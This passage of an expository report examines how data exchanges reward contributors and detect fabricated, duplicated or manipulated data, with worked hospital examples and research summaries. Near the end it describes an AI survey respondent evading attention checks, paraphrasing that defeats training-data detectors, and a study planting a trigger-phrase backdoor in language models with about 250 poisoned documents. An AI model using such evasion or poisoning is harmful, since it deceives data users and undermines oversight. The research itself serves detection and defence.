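Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this problem is general. Their example is students who grade one another's essays. Reading an essay takes effort, but students can see its length at a glance, and they will agree if they all grade by length.

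The proof concerns rules that an operator can use without knowing how the reports should be distributed. Such an operator can't tell which signal it is paying for. If essay length happens to vary in the same way as careful grades do, students earn exactly as much by grading on length, without having to read the essays. So for any such rule, there are situations in which everybody prefers the lazy equilibrium. The theorem doesn't apply to an operator that knows more about the distribution, but that operator may still face the same problem, as the pact to report 30 showed. Gao and colleagues conclude that the operator needs some trusted reports of its own.

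### Fakes from the same generator

A language model could serve as such a shared signal for fabricated data. If several hospitals ask the same model for plausible trial results, their fabricated results will tend to agree, even if the hospitals have never communicated. The figures below are calculated from the hospital example, not taken from an experiment.

Under the rule that deducts 0.04 times the squared gap between a hospital's average and everyone else's, an honest hospital loses about 0.41, half in deductions and half in collection costs. A hospital that instead submits 20 fabricated values centred exactly on a model's guess loses 0.37 if the guess is 3 points from the truth, so it does better by fabricating even when everyone else is honest. The two losses are equal when the guess is off by about 3.2 points.

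This doesn't contradict the proof of truthfulness, which assumes that a hospital knows only what it can learn from its own records. A hospital with a broadly trained model also has outside knowledge, like the contributor who knew the coin's bias from elsewhere.

If the model's guess is 5 points off, a lone fabricator loses about 1.0 and would do better by being honest. But each additional hospital that uses the same model pulls the average towards the model's guess. Once eight of the other 24 are using it, a fabricator loses 0.45 and an honest hospital loses 0.52. The remaining hospitals now have a reason to switch, which grows stronger as more of them do. When all 25 have switched, they agree perfectly on an answer that is 5 points off.

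An operator could generate data with the popular models and look for submissions that resemble it, but genuine data will resemble it too if the models are roughly right. Adding a model's guess to the operator's prior helps against a lone fabricator but not against many at once. Under the mutual-information score, if all 25 hospitals each submit 20 made-up values whose average is exactly what the prior predicts, each still scores about 1.50, the same as if all had reported honestly, and saves the cost of collecting data.

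Hospitals might use different models, or prompt them differently, and their fakes would agree less closely. It matters how far the models err in the same direction, because averaging doesn't remove an error that all the fakes share.

### Paying twice for the same data

A contributor can duplicate records without colluding with anyone. An operator that pays by the record pays ten times as much for two records submitted ten times each. Sim and colleagues show that duplicates can also raise a dataset's value under a more sophisticated measure, when the operator measures how much the data reduce uncertainty and treats every record as a separate, genuine observation. In the hospital example, with the prior used for the mutual-information score, two records are worth 0.55 on this measure. Repeated ten times, they are worth 1.52, as much as 20 genuine records.

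Comparing a submission with other people's data corrects this, but it doesn't help with rules that divide a fixed sum among contributors according to what each adds. Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, give an example with two sellers who offer identical data. Under the Shapley value, the average on which Data Shapley is based, each earns half the revenue. If one seller offers a second copy under a false name, the market sees three equal sellers, and the cheat collects two thirds. With $K$ extra copies, its share is

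$$\frac{1+K}{2+K},$$

and the honest seller's share shrinks towards zero.

*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) formally requires that a seller who copies data receive at most a small margin more for the original and all its copies than for the original alone. Its remedy is to reduce the payment for data that resemble other data on offer. This lowers the copier's pay, but honest sellers whose data happen to be similar also lose money, and some of the revenue goes to nobody.

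*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proposes the Banzhaf value, which gives every possible group of other sellers the same weight. In the two-seller example, a seller adds something only when no other copy is present, which happens in one of two cases, so each earns 1/2. With one false copy, it happens in one of four, so the cheat's two accounts earn 1/4 each and it gains nothing. A second false copy reduces the cheat's total to 3/8. But the honest seller's payoff falls to 1/4 with the first copy and 1/8 with the second, so a rival can hurt that seller at no loss to itself with one copy, or by giving up 1/8 with two.

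Falconer and colleagues want a seller's pay to stay the same however many copies the seller makes. Their market sells forecasts, and each seller supplies a variable, such as the recent output of a wind farm. To value a group of variables, the operator has to fill in the variables outside it, usually by predicting them from those in the group. A copy then earns credit for information that comes from the original, because the copy makes the original easy to predict. Falconer and colleagues fill in the missing variables without using the connection between variables, so a variable earns money only if the forecasting model relies on it. If the copy is the original plus some random noise, a model with enough data gives it no weight, and the copy earns nothing.

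They tested this on seven years of simulated hourly output from nine wind farms in South Carolina. One farm bought forecasts, and six others sold data that improved those forecasts by 13.3% on new observations. When one seller added four copies of its data, it became the best-paid seller under the usual method, but nobody's pay changed under the new one. The new method can give erratic payments when variables are strongly correlated and data are scarce. Its proof covers only copies with added noise, but this limit seems minor because an operator can find exact copies by comparing files.

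### One member with many accounts

A contributor with enough accounts can also use data from some of them to confirm data from the others. Suppose someone opens 100 accounts alongside the 25 genuine hospitals, and each account submits 20 invented values that average 10 too high. Under the money rule, each false account loses only 0.16 in deductions, because most of the data it is compared with come from the same owner, while each honest hospital loses 2.8. If the operator pays every account a fixed 0.41, just enough to cover an honest hospital's expected costs, the false accounts make a total profit of about 24.

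False accounts also undermine rules that reward contributors with data. Under C3D, a hospital with ten accounts, each submitting the same 20 genuine records, receives ten versions of most of the other hospitals' data, each with separately drawn noise. Averaging them cuts the noise variance from about 283 to about 28 and the hospital's squared error from 0.54 to roughly 0.25, close to the 0.20 it would have under full sharing. Reusing the same random errors and only scaling them for each account would be worse, because the operator reveals the noise level and two versions of a record would then be enough to work out the original exactly.

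Sim and colleagues, like Chen, Shen and Zheng, assume that nobody submits data under several identities. That is reasonable for an exchange among licensed hospitals or well-known drug companies, whose identities an operator can check once. The assumption is much less reasonable for a marketplace open to anyone with a phone, as Kled's complaints about fake identity documents suggest.

### Honest hospitals with unusual patients

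Peer comparison can also punish an honest hospital. Suppose one of the 25 hospitals treats mostly older patients, whose results average 10 points higher than other patients'. It collects 20 records and submits them unchanged.

| Outcome | Typical honest hospital | Honest hospital with unusual patients | Hospital that invents 20 values averaging 10 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction under the money rule | 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
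| Average noise variance under C3D | 283 | About 3,100 | Almost 3,000 |

The unusual hospital does slightly worse than the fabricator, because its genuine records also vary by chance. Clinton and colleagues state openly that the proofs assume all contributors' data come from the same distribution.

If the hospital knows that its patients differ, honesty is no longer its best strategy. It can subtract 10 from every result and receive the same small deduction as everyone else. The pool then looks more consistent, but members don't learn that the treatment works differently in older patients, which may have been the most useful information this hospital had. Lehmann raises a similar worry that experts rewarded for matching another group's median forecast may withhold knowledge that the other group is unlikely to have.

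Differences between hospitals do less damage if the hospitals don't know about them. Suppose each hospital's true mean varies around the overall mean with a standard deviation of 2, and no hospital knows whether its own is high or low. Each hospital's own average is still its best guess of what the others will report, so under the money rule it has no reason to alter its records. Its deduction rises by about 0.17, which the operator can refund. An exchange that rewards hospitals with data can't refund the extra noise, which raises the average variance under C3D from 283 to about 400.

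When the operator knows how the populations differ, it can make the correction itself. Sim and colleagues' mechanism lets each member's data relate to the shared unknown differently, provided everybody agrees on those relationships in advance. For the unusual hospital, the operator would subtract the 10 points before the comparison and leave the submitted records unchanged. But members can't agree on the size of the difference beforehand if it is one of the things they are using the exchange to find out.

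The operator can then compare a hospital's older patients only with other hospitals' older patients. Each group of patients in effect becomes a separate quantity to estimate, as in the mechanism that Clinton and colleagues designed for members with different costs. Splitting the data this way makes the comparison fairer but weaker, because each record is compared with fewer others. If the 25 hospitals have 20 patients each and one in ten is elderly, an elderly patient's record is compared with about 48 others instead of 480. A hospital whose patients are unlike those at any other hospital can't be checked at all.

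### When members gain from others' mistakes

So far, the hospitals have been indifferent to one another's results, but drug companies and banks may prefer their rivals to be wrong. Dorner and colleagues study such competitors in their work on simple distortions of data.

The hospital example shows what can happen. Suppose a hospital adds $b$ to each of its 20 records. It knows what it added, so its own estimate doesn't suffer. If the other 24 average all 500 records, the lie shifts each of their estimates by $b/25$ and raises their combined squared error by

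$$24 \times \frac{b^2}{625} = 0.0384\,b^2.$$

If the operator only pools the data, a hospital that gains anything from its rivals' errors will want to make $b$ as large as it can hide. Under the money rule, the lie adds $0.04\,b^2$ to the hospital's deduction. Let $\lambda$ be the hospital's gain from each unit of its rivals' combined error. The hospital stays honest if $\lambda$ is less than about 1.04. If $\lambda$ is higher, every increase in $b$ is profitable, so the hospital jumps from complete honesty to the largest lie it can hide.

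The operator can raise the penalty, but it also determines how much data members collect. Quadrupling it would keep hospitals honest up to a $\lambda$ of about 4.2, but would also lead each to collect 40 records instead of 20.

Withholding data is a weaker deterrent, because a member can lose only what the exchange would have given it. Under C3D, a hospital that tells an enormous lie still receives 20 clean records. If it collects 80 of its own, it can limit its loss to 1.8, about 1.1 more than if it had been honest. A company that could take a market from a rival by misleading it might accept that loss.

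### Banks that changed their ratings before sharing them

In Argentina, competing banks altered information just before a reform made them share it. The banks rated each borrower from 1 (the safest) to 5 and reported the ratings to the central bank. They had to give a 3 or worse to borrowers who were far behind on payments, but they could choose freely between 1 and 2. The central bank shared a borrower's ratings with other lenders only if the borrower owed at least $200,000 in total. In April 1998, it announced that from July it would also share the ratings of about 540,000 smaller borrowers.

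*Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation* (Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess, 2016) compares 389 borrowers who owed $150,000 to $200,000, and whose ratings were about to become visible to rival banks, with 1,375 who owed $200,000 to $250,000 and whose ratings were already visible. For three months, banks knew that rivals would see their ratings of the first group but had not yet seen their rivals' ratings. Any unusual changes in that period could not have resulted from learning from other banks.

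They expected banks to lie in two directions. A bank that is a good customer's only lender would want rivals to think the customer is risky, so that they won't try to poach it. A bank that shares a weak customer with other lenders would want them to think the customer is safe, so that they won't rush to withdraw their loans.

The banks changed ratings in both directions. Top-rated borrowers with a single lender became about 3 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than the comparison group, when the usual probability was about 1%. Local banks, which tend to know the most about their customers, accounted for all of this effect. Borrowers with a rating of 2 and several lenders became about 9 percentage points more likely to be upgraded, when the usual probability was 16%.

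An approaching recession could explain some downgrades, but not why they stopped once the ratings were public, or why weaker borrowers with several lenders were upgraded at the same time. If banks had only been correcting their files, the ratings should have become better at predicting defaults, but they became worse.

The reform still did some good. Highly rated borrowers who had depended on a single bank began to borrow more from foreign banks. But those whose banks had downgraded them in the meantime missed out and became more dependent on their local banks.

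The banks had to share their data and got no reward for accuracy. They altered ratings, which are opinions, rather than payment records. An exchange of measurements may be safer than an exchange of judgements, such as a doctor's assessment of how ill a patient is. The central bank audited a random sample of each bank's loans every month, but an auditor can hardly prove that a rating of 2 should have been a 1. The banks raised some ratings and lowered others, so the averages showed little sign of the changes either.

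Peer comparison would probably not have stopped the banks from misreporting ratings. A borrower with one lender has no second rating to compare with the first. A weak borrower with several lenders has several ratings, but those lenders all have the same reason to inflate them, so paying the lenders for agreement could have rewarded inflated ratings.

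## What statistical tests on submitted data can detect

An operator can compare submissions to find out which are false, without using the results to set rewards. A test's **false alarm rate** is the share of honest submissions that it flags, and its **power** is the share of false submissions that it flags. The operator sets the false alarm rate by choosing a threshold. The power then depends on how much data there is and how far the false data are from the truth. A test with a 5% false alarm rate and 5% power is no better than flagging 5% of submissions at random.

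### One invented record in ten

Suppose a hospital invents a tenth of its records, and the invented ones average one standard deviation too high. The file's average is then a tenth of a standard deviation too high. Suppose also the operator knows the true mean exactly, as if it had unlimited honest data.

The average of $n$ records has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the file is off by $0.1\sqrt{n}$ standard errors. For a 5% false alarm rate, the operator flags any file whose average is more than 1.96 standard errors from the truth. To flag the false file 80% of the time, the expected gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold:

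$$0.1\sqrt{n} = 1.96 + 0.84, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = 28^2 = 784.$$

A hospital that submits 20 records, two of them invented, is far below this. The same test flags such a hospital about 7% of the time, compared with 5% for an honest one.

If a share $f$ of the records is invented and the invented ones are $\delta$ standard deviations off, the number needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8}{f\delta}\right)^2.$$

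Halving the share of fakes therefore quadruples the number of records needed to detect them. Detecting one fake in a hundred takes about 78,000 records. In a larger file, the operator can detect a smaller share of fakes, but the contributor can include more fakes in total without being caught. The operator reaches 80% power at 280 fakes in a file of 10,000, and at 2,800 in a file of a million.

A real operator doesn't know the true mean. If it compares the file with 480 records from 24 other hospitals, the average of those records also differs from the true mean by chance, so the test's power never rises above 59%, however many records the suspected hospital submits.

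A test on averages ignores some of the information in the data. A test that gives extra weight to unusually high values, designed for exactly this pattern of fabrication, would need about 430 records instead of 784, but the operator would have to know in advance what the fakes looked like. If the fakes were centred on the true mean, a test on averages would never detect them.

### Twenty records made from five

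Now suppose a hospital collects five real records and submits 20 values drawn from a bell curve around their average. As before, the standard deviation is 10 and everyone knows it.

The average of five real records has a variance of $100/5 = 20$, and drawing 20 values around it adds another $100/20 = 5$. The submitted average therefore has a variance of 25, compared with 5 for an honest file of 20 records. The operator compares the submitted average with the average of 20 honest records from another hospital, which also has a variance of 5.

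If both hospitals are honest, the gap between their averages has a variance of 10, so a 5% test flags gaps larger than $1.96\sqrt{10} \approx 6.2$. With the fake file, the gap has a variance of 30 and a standard deviation of about 5.5, so the test flags it only 26% of the time.

The table gives the same calculation for other files of 20 records and for larger reference samples.

| What the hospital submits | Flagged against 20 honest records | Against 480 | Against the true mean |
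|---|---|---|---|
| 20 honest records | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 18 honest records and two invented ones that average 10 too high | 6% | 7% | 7% |
| 20 of its 25 records, without the five lowest | 19% | 32% | 34% |
| 20 draws from a curve fitted to ten records | 17% | 25% | 26% |
| 20 draws from a curve fitted to five records | 26% | 37% | 38% |
| 20 draws from a curve fitted to two records | 42% | 55% | 55% |
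| 20 draws from a curve centred 10 too high | 89% | 99% | 99% |

The test nearly always catches a hospital that invents all its records and guesses badly, but it usually misses one that collects a quarter of the records, five in this case, and invents the rest around their average. More reference data helps only up to a point, because the average of five real records is often close to the truth. Checking the shape of the distribution doesn't help, because the invented values come from a bell curve with the right spread. If the hospital also had to estimate the spread from its five records, the fabrication would sometimes be detectable.

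False alarms matter more when the operator tests everyone. Suppose one of 25 hospitals submits draws from a curve fitted to five records. A test against the other hospitals' data with a 5% false alarm rate flags that hospital 37% of the time. It also flags an average of 1.2 of the 24 honest hospitals, so fewer than a quarter of the hospitals it flags have fabricated data. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.2% raises that share to about three quarters, but the test then detects the fabricating hospital only 16% of the time.

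An operator that keeps its results can detect more. If the hospital does this in five rounds, with five new records each time, and the operator adds up the squared gaps, the power rises to about 81% at the same 5% false alarm rate. Small contributors that submit only once are therefore the hardest to check. Even a low chance of detection may deter them if the fine is high enough.

### Records with many fields

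Most real records contain more than one number, which can make fabrication easier or harder to detect. Suppose each record has 100 independent measurements, a tenth of the records are invented, and the invented ones are one standard deviation off in a single measurement. If the operator doesn't know which measurement to check, it can add up the squared gaps for all 100. But the other 99 add only noise, so the operator needs about 4,000 records instead of 784. When the number of measurements is large, the number of records needed grows with its square root.

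If the invented records are one standard deviation off in every measurement, about 40 records are enough to detect the fabrication. A fabricator who has to fill 100 fields can make a mistake in any of them, and real fields also depend on one another in ways that are hard to copy.

These figures are for data that follow bell curves. Distribution testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how many records a test needs when the data could follow any pattern. The answer depends on $k$, the number of possible distinct records, which doubles with each added yes-or-no field.

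The next table shows how three standard tasks scale, omitting constant factors and the precision required. The formulas come from *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) and *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2025).

| Task | Growth | 10 fields | 20 fields | 30 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the data match a distribution that the operator knows completely? | $\sqrt{k}$ | 32 | 1,000 | 33,000 |
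| Do two unknown sources have the same distribution? | $k^{2/3}$ | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| How far is a source from a uniform distribution? | $k/\log k$ | 150 | 76,000 | 52 million |

The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem. Suppose an operator wants to know whether all of the million or so combinations of 20 fields are equally common, or whether half of them never occur. In a sample of 100 records, the operator will almost certainly see no combination twice in either case, so it can't tell the two cases apart. Repeats become likely only at around 1,000 records.

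An exchange usually faces a problem closer to the one in the last row. Honest hospitals have slightly different patients, so the operator wants a test that tolerates small differences and detects large ones. Herman and Rothblum (2024) point out in *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* that this tolerance often raises the number of records needed to nearly the number of possible distinct records.

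These are worst cases, and an operator may need far less data if it knows which differences to look for. But it then has no protection against differences it didn't think of.

### How many fakes can pass any test

Axelrod, Garg and colleagues (2019), in *Sample Amplification*, ask how many fakes a contributor can add without being caught by the best possible test. Their checker has unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the true distribution, but it sees only the finished file and must accept genuine files at least three quarters of the time. The contributor succeeds if its padded file passes each such test at least two thirds of the time.

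When records follow a bell curve in $d$ dimensions with a known spread and an unknown mean, a contributor with $n$ genuine records can add a number of fakes proportional to

$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{d}},$$

and no method can do better except by a constant factor. With a single measurement, the contributor can add some fixed percentage to its file. With 100 measurements, the limit is about a tenth of that. For records that can take $k$ different forms, the limit is proportional to $n/\sqrt{k}$.

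For data that follow a bell curve, a contributor can draw new records around the average of the real ones, then shift the real ones slightly so that the two groups no longer look related. Without the shift, a contributor with few records compared to the number of dimensions can't safely add even one. Submitting only draws from the fitted curve, as the hospital with five records did, works poorly when records have many dimensions, because the errors in the fitted average show up in every dimension at once.

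A contributor can pad its file this way without knowing the true distribution well, unless the checker can see all the original records as well as the padded file. Axelrod and colleagues leave open how much it would help the checker to see only a random sample of the originals, which is roughly what an auditor sees.

### Proving a claim to someone with little data

An operator may be able to check a claim about a large dataset by questioning its owner, even if the operator has only a few genuine records from the same source. Computer scientists call the owner the prover and the operator the verifier. The verifier's method must expose false claims however cleverly the prover lies.

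Chiesa and Gur began with written proofs, in which the prover lists how often each of the $k$ possible records occurs. The verifier needs no data to calculate whether a source with these frequencies would have the claimed property. It then uses about $\sqrt{k}$ of its own records to test whether they match the frequencies. If each record has 20 yes-or-no fields, the verifier could check a claim about how evenly the data are spread with about 1,000 records instead of 76,000, ignoring constants, but the proof would list about a million frequencies.

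Herman and Rothblum (2022), in *Verifying The Unseen*, avoid the long list by having the two sides exchange two messages. The number of records, the length of the messages and the verifier's computing time then all grow roughly as $\sqrt{k}$. This works for properties that don't depend on what the records are called, such as the number of different kinds.

Their 2024 method covers nearly any property that a computer could check in reasonable time from a full list of frequencies. It takes four messages and relies on a standard cryptographic assumption, so it protects only against provers with realistic computing power. An honest prover needs roughly as many records as there are possible forms. If the source is a limited population, its size matters instead of the number of forms, apart from a modest overhead. The square root of 310 million, the number of patients in Epic's Cosmos, is about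 18,000.

Questioning the prover can be more powerful than reading a proof because the verifier can keep secrets. Suppose a seller claims that its data are full of patterns, and a buyer suspects that they are uniform noise. The buyer secretly flips a coin. On heads it shows the seller a genuine record from the source, and on tails a record made up by choosing every field at random. The seller has to say whether the record is genuine.

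If the data are far from uniform, a seller that knows them well might answer 90% of the buyer's questions correctly, but if they are uniform, no seller can do better than guess. If the buyer asks ten questions and requires at least eight right answers, the honest seller passes 93% of the time and a seller that only guesses passes 5% of the time. This test uses about five of the buyer's genuine records. Canonne and colleagues prove that a buyer can verify non-uniformity with a fixed number of records, however many different values a record can take.

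Checking the opposite claim, that the data are uniform, still takes about $\sqrt{k}$ records. A lying prover can answer every question as an honest one would if the claim were true, so the verifier can expose the lie only if its own records differ from what the claim predicts. The same argument applies to the hospitals. To check whether a claimed treatment effect is right to within a tenth of a standard deviation, an operator needs about as many records of its own as it would without the prover's help, because proofs reduce the data needed to check complicated claims but not a simple average.

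The verifier's own records may also be confidential. In *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026) study verifiers that must limit how much any one record affects what the prover sees. They prove that if the limit is strict and there is only one exchange of messages, the verifier could do about as well by sending random numbers as by basing its questions on secret data.

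A verifier can reduce the number of records it needs much further if it can request genuine records of a particular kind, such as those of women over 80 with diabetes. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) studies this setting. Du and colleagues report that the number of records needed in this setting grows only with a power of the logarithm of $k$.

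All these methods prove properties of a data source, and the verifier must have genuine records from that source. They don't prove that a contributor collected the particular records in its file. For example, Herman and Rothblum's method can verify that a model is close to the best possible fit to a dataset. In federated learning, this could show that a member had trained its model properly. But the proof would still succeed if the verifier's sample came from a dataset that the member had invented.

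### False data in clinical trials

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, found false data in submitted trials far more often when he could see individual patients' records. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) covers 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle found false data in 67 of the 153 trials for which he had individual records (44%), and in six of the other 373 (2%). He judged 40 of the trials with individual records and three of those without to be fatally flawed.

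The two groups weren't alike, because the journal at first asked for individual records only when something looked suspicious. From March 2019, it asked for them routinely from seven countries, most of which submitted many trials. But 43% of the 137 sets of records it received after that change still contained false data, so suspicion alone doesn't explain the high figure. The choice of countries may explain part of it. Carlisle also stresses that the classifications are his own opinion, and false data can result from honest mistakes.

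Carlisle also ran a test that needs only the published averages. When a trial assigns patients to groups at random, the groups should differ in age, height and weight by about as much as chance predicts. Much larger or smaller differences suggest a problem with the data. At a threshold of 1%, the test flagged 12 of the 73 trials in which he found false data, so its power was about 16%. It also flagged 13 of the other 453 trials, or 3%, though some of those 13 may have contained false data that nobody found.

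Individual records helped because people who invent data are often careless. Carlisle sorted the rows, coloured the cells by value and looked for repeated sequences. In one trial with 536 patients, he found copied blocks after sorting the rows by age, height and weight, but the journal had already published the trial. Three trials by the same authors shared some patients, with details such as age or height changed, which he noticed only when he looked at the three files together. Summary figures occasionally revealed fabrication too. One trial reported 32 rates, all with an even number of patients in the numerator. If odd and even numbers were equally likely, this would happen by chance in about one in four billion trials.

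The 44% figure is a share of submissions, so it doesn't measure the checks' power to detect false data. Nobody knows how many false trials Carlisle missed, and he admits he missed some on first reading. A fabricator who drew every patient from a well-fitted model would leave no copied blocks.

Bramley (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, also found that identifying a problematic trial often depends on having individual records. *Balloon catheter plus concurrent vaginal misoprostol versus vaginal misoprostol alone* (2026), a review of ways to induce labour, obtained records from eight of 22 trials. The reviewers excluded three of the eight after finding duplicated data that the trials' authors didn't explain. Those three had supplied 604 of the 1,253 patients.

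Simply asking for the records can also improve the data. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that *Anaesthesia* requested them for 68 trials under review. Researchers supplied them for 59 trials and, for six, reported errors in their own manuscripts before anyone had pointed them out. One group withdrew its paper without sending any data.

The test on published averages also has an unreliable false alarm rate. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, applied it to 568 published trials from all fields of medicine. At thresholds that should have flagged 10% of properly randomised trials, it flagged 26% of the sample. Some of the excess may be fraud, but confusion between standard deviations and standard errors could explain about a fifth of the flagged trials. The test also assumes that a patient's characteristics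 are unrelated. If they were all strongly correlated, it would have flagged only 9%.

Most data exchanges would have even more trouble setting a threshold. In a randomised trial, the groups should differ at the start only by chance, but there is no comparable rule for how one hospital's patients should differ from another's.

### Machine-written answers and text

Online surveys have long used simple checks to remove careless or automated answers. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that kept up a consistent persona and remembered its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials, so the power of those checks against it was 0.2%. Real people sometimes fail them through inattention, so removing everyone who fails may raise the share of fakes.

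Machine-written text should be easier to detect in a large collection, because small differences add up over many documents. When Clinton and colleagues padded a set of 500 questions with machine-written ones, the average Cramér–von Mises statistic was 0.86, well above the 0.46 threshold for a 5% test on a single feature. But half of that file was fake, and a weak model wrote the fakes.

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for text of unknown origin that doesn't require knowing which model might have written it. The test measures how varied the vocabulary is, how often rare phrases occur, and how much the text's predictability varies across three small language models. It combines these measurements into one score, the text's distance from a reference sample written before generative AI was common.

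The threshold was again hard to set. When the researchers set it for a 5% false alarm rate using the same 15 documents they had used to fit the reference, the method flagged 21% of honest legal, clinical and encyclopedic texts. Using a separate set of 100 documents lowered the rate to between 4.4% and 6.7%. In an exchange with 24 honest members, this would reduce the number of false accusations from about five to about one.

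Myakala and colleagues found that a randomly chosen machine-written document had a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen human one 81% to 97% of the time, depending on the model that wrote it, compared with 50% for random guessing. The experiments were very small, with 12 documents of each kind and generators of 135 million parameters or fewer, and most of the "legal" and "clinical" texts came from templates. The researchers assume that nobody is trying to fool the test, and say that someone who knew the three measures could write text that evades them. They didn't test paraphrased text.

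Paraphrasing the training data greatly weakens a related kind of detector, which tests whether a model was trained on a particular text. An exchange might use one to check whether a member had trained its model on someone else's documents. In *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models either on Wikipedia articles or on versions that another model had rewritten in a lyrical style, then ran five standard detectors on the original articles. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detectors caught 85% to 100% of the articles when the model had been trained on the originals, but only 0% to 10% when it had been trained on the rewritten versions.

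Li and colleagues recover much of the signal by inferring the likely style of the rewriting and rewriting the originals in that style before testing. This shows how misleading a near-perfect score can be when the person being tested hasn't yet tried to avoid detection. SynthSentry's task is different, so the result doesn't show how well machine-written text can evade it.

### Fakes too few to detect

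If no possible test can distinguish a padded file from a genuine one, the padding can't do much harm to an analysis of that file, because any analysis that gave very different results on the two files could itself serve as a test. Axelrod and colleagues make this point about their own method. The contributor gets credit for records it never collected, but anyone who uses the file is hardly worse off than they would be with a genuine file of the same size.

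The reassuring argument applies only to individual files. Suppose each of the 25 hospitals submits 18 genuine records and two invented ones that average 10 points too high. Each file passes about as often as an honest one, particularly since the data it is compared with have the same bias. But the pooled average is one point too high, more than twice its standard error of 0.45.

A small bias can also matter if a decision is close. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 AI-generated responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election.

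The argument also doesn't cover fakes that one test misses but another could find. In an extreme example, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, added documents to training data that taught language models to produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

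For the largest model, these documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. If the same share of a hospital's records were shifted by one standard deviation, a test on averages would need about three trillion records to detect it. The model learned from the documents because they all contained the same unusual pattern and nothing else in the training data contradicted it. In an average, a fake record counts the same as any other, so 250 fakes among millions barely change the result.

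The experiment used a harmless behaviour, and later training might remove some kinds of poisoning. But its result means an operator can't choose a safe percentage of fakes and design its tests around that. A search for repeated odd phrases might find documents that no summary statistic would reveal, if the operator had some idea what to look for.

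## Held-out data, audits and the cost of faking records

Peer comparison and statistical tests usually check a submission against data from other contributors, so they can fail when those data are false too. An operator is better protected if it can learn part of the truth some other way. It can collect a few genuine records and keep them secret, or send someone to check submitted records against patients' files. It can also require records that are expensive to fake.

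### Rewards for predicting secret data

Sim and colleagues give the operator a validation set, $T^*$, which consists of genuine data that no contributor has seen. If a group of contributors $C$ submits the combined dataset $D_C$, the value of that dataset is

$$v(D_C) = \log p(T^* \mid D_C) - \log p(T^*).$$

This is the mutual-information score with the secret data in place of the other contributors' data. The value is high if someone who had seen only $D_C$ would have predicted the secret data well.

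The operator could pay each contributor the value of its own dataset, but it would then pay in full for data that somebody else had already supplied. Sim and colleagues instead pay the Shapley value, which is a contributor's average addition to the groups it could join. With $n$ contributors in the set $N$, this is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-1-|C|)!}{n!}\,\big[v(D_{C\cup\{i\}}) - v(D_C)\big].$$

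Suppose two contributors' datasets and the validation set each contain four flips of a coin, three of them heads. Either contributor's dataset alone is worth 0.46, and the two together are worth 0.57. A contributor's data adds 0.46 if it is added first and about 0.11 if it is added second, so each contributor earns the average, 0.28.

In one simulation, the first contributor has 400 records, the second has 300 different ones, and the third has 250 that the first also holds. On their own, the third contributor's data are worth slightly more than the second's (0.135 vs. 0.131), but the third contributor's Shapley value is lower (0.042 vs. 0.049) because those data add little once the first contributor's are in the pool.

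The proof that honesty is best relies on three assumptions:

- All contributors accept the same statistical model and prior, including how each dataset relates to the unknown quantity.
- The validation set really comes from the source that the model describes.
- Each contributor believes that the others' submissions also fit the model.

A contributor can't influence the terms $v(D_C)$ for groups it doesn't belong to. Submitting its true dataset maximises the expected value of the combined data for every group it could join. The Shapley value gives these combined values positive weights, so honesty also maximises the contributor's expected Shapley value. The third assumption is needed only because the Shapley value depends on other contributors' data. If the operator pays each contributor only $v(D_i)$, honesty is best whatever the others submit.

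### What a few genuine records can do

Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy proved that no payment rule in their marketplace could make collecting data a dominant strategy. But their broker had nothing except the submissions. Suppose the operator of the hospital exchange collects 20 records itself, and deducts 0.04 times the squared gap between a hospital's average and its own. A hospital with $n$ genuine records then expects to lose

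$$0.04\left(\frac{100}{n} + \frac{100}{20}\right) + 0.01n,$$

which is smallest at $n = 20$. The other hospitals' submissions don't appear in the formula. Honest collection is therefore a dominant strategy for a hospital that cares only about this payment and judges strategies by their worst case.

The operator can use the same 20 records to check all 25 hospitals, so the protection costs 0.20 in total, and the operator can add those records to the pool afterwards. If the hospitals all agree to submit an invented list that averages 30 when the true effect is zero, each now loses about 36, whereas under peer comparison they lost nothing.

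Held-out data also help when hospitals all use the same language model. A hospital whose model guesses the true effect to within about 3.2 points still does better by fabricating, as it did under peer comparison. But this limit no longer rises as more hospitals use the same model, so a model that is 5 points off can't lead them all to report the same wrong effect.

### Five manipulations and a noisy yardstick

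Sim and colleagues tested their rewards on simulated data, heart-disease records, measurements from a power plant and images of blood cells. One contributor tried five manipulations while the others were honest. The table shows that contributor's average Shapley value, in thousandths, in a simulation with 20 contributors.

| What the contributor submits | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Its true dataset | 16.1 |
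| Half of its records | 11.0 |
| All its records, with noise added to the outcomes | 11.4 |
| Three copies of every record | 16.1 |
| Its records plus mislabelled synthetic ones | −5.8 |
| All its records, with noise added to the other fields | 6.2 |

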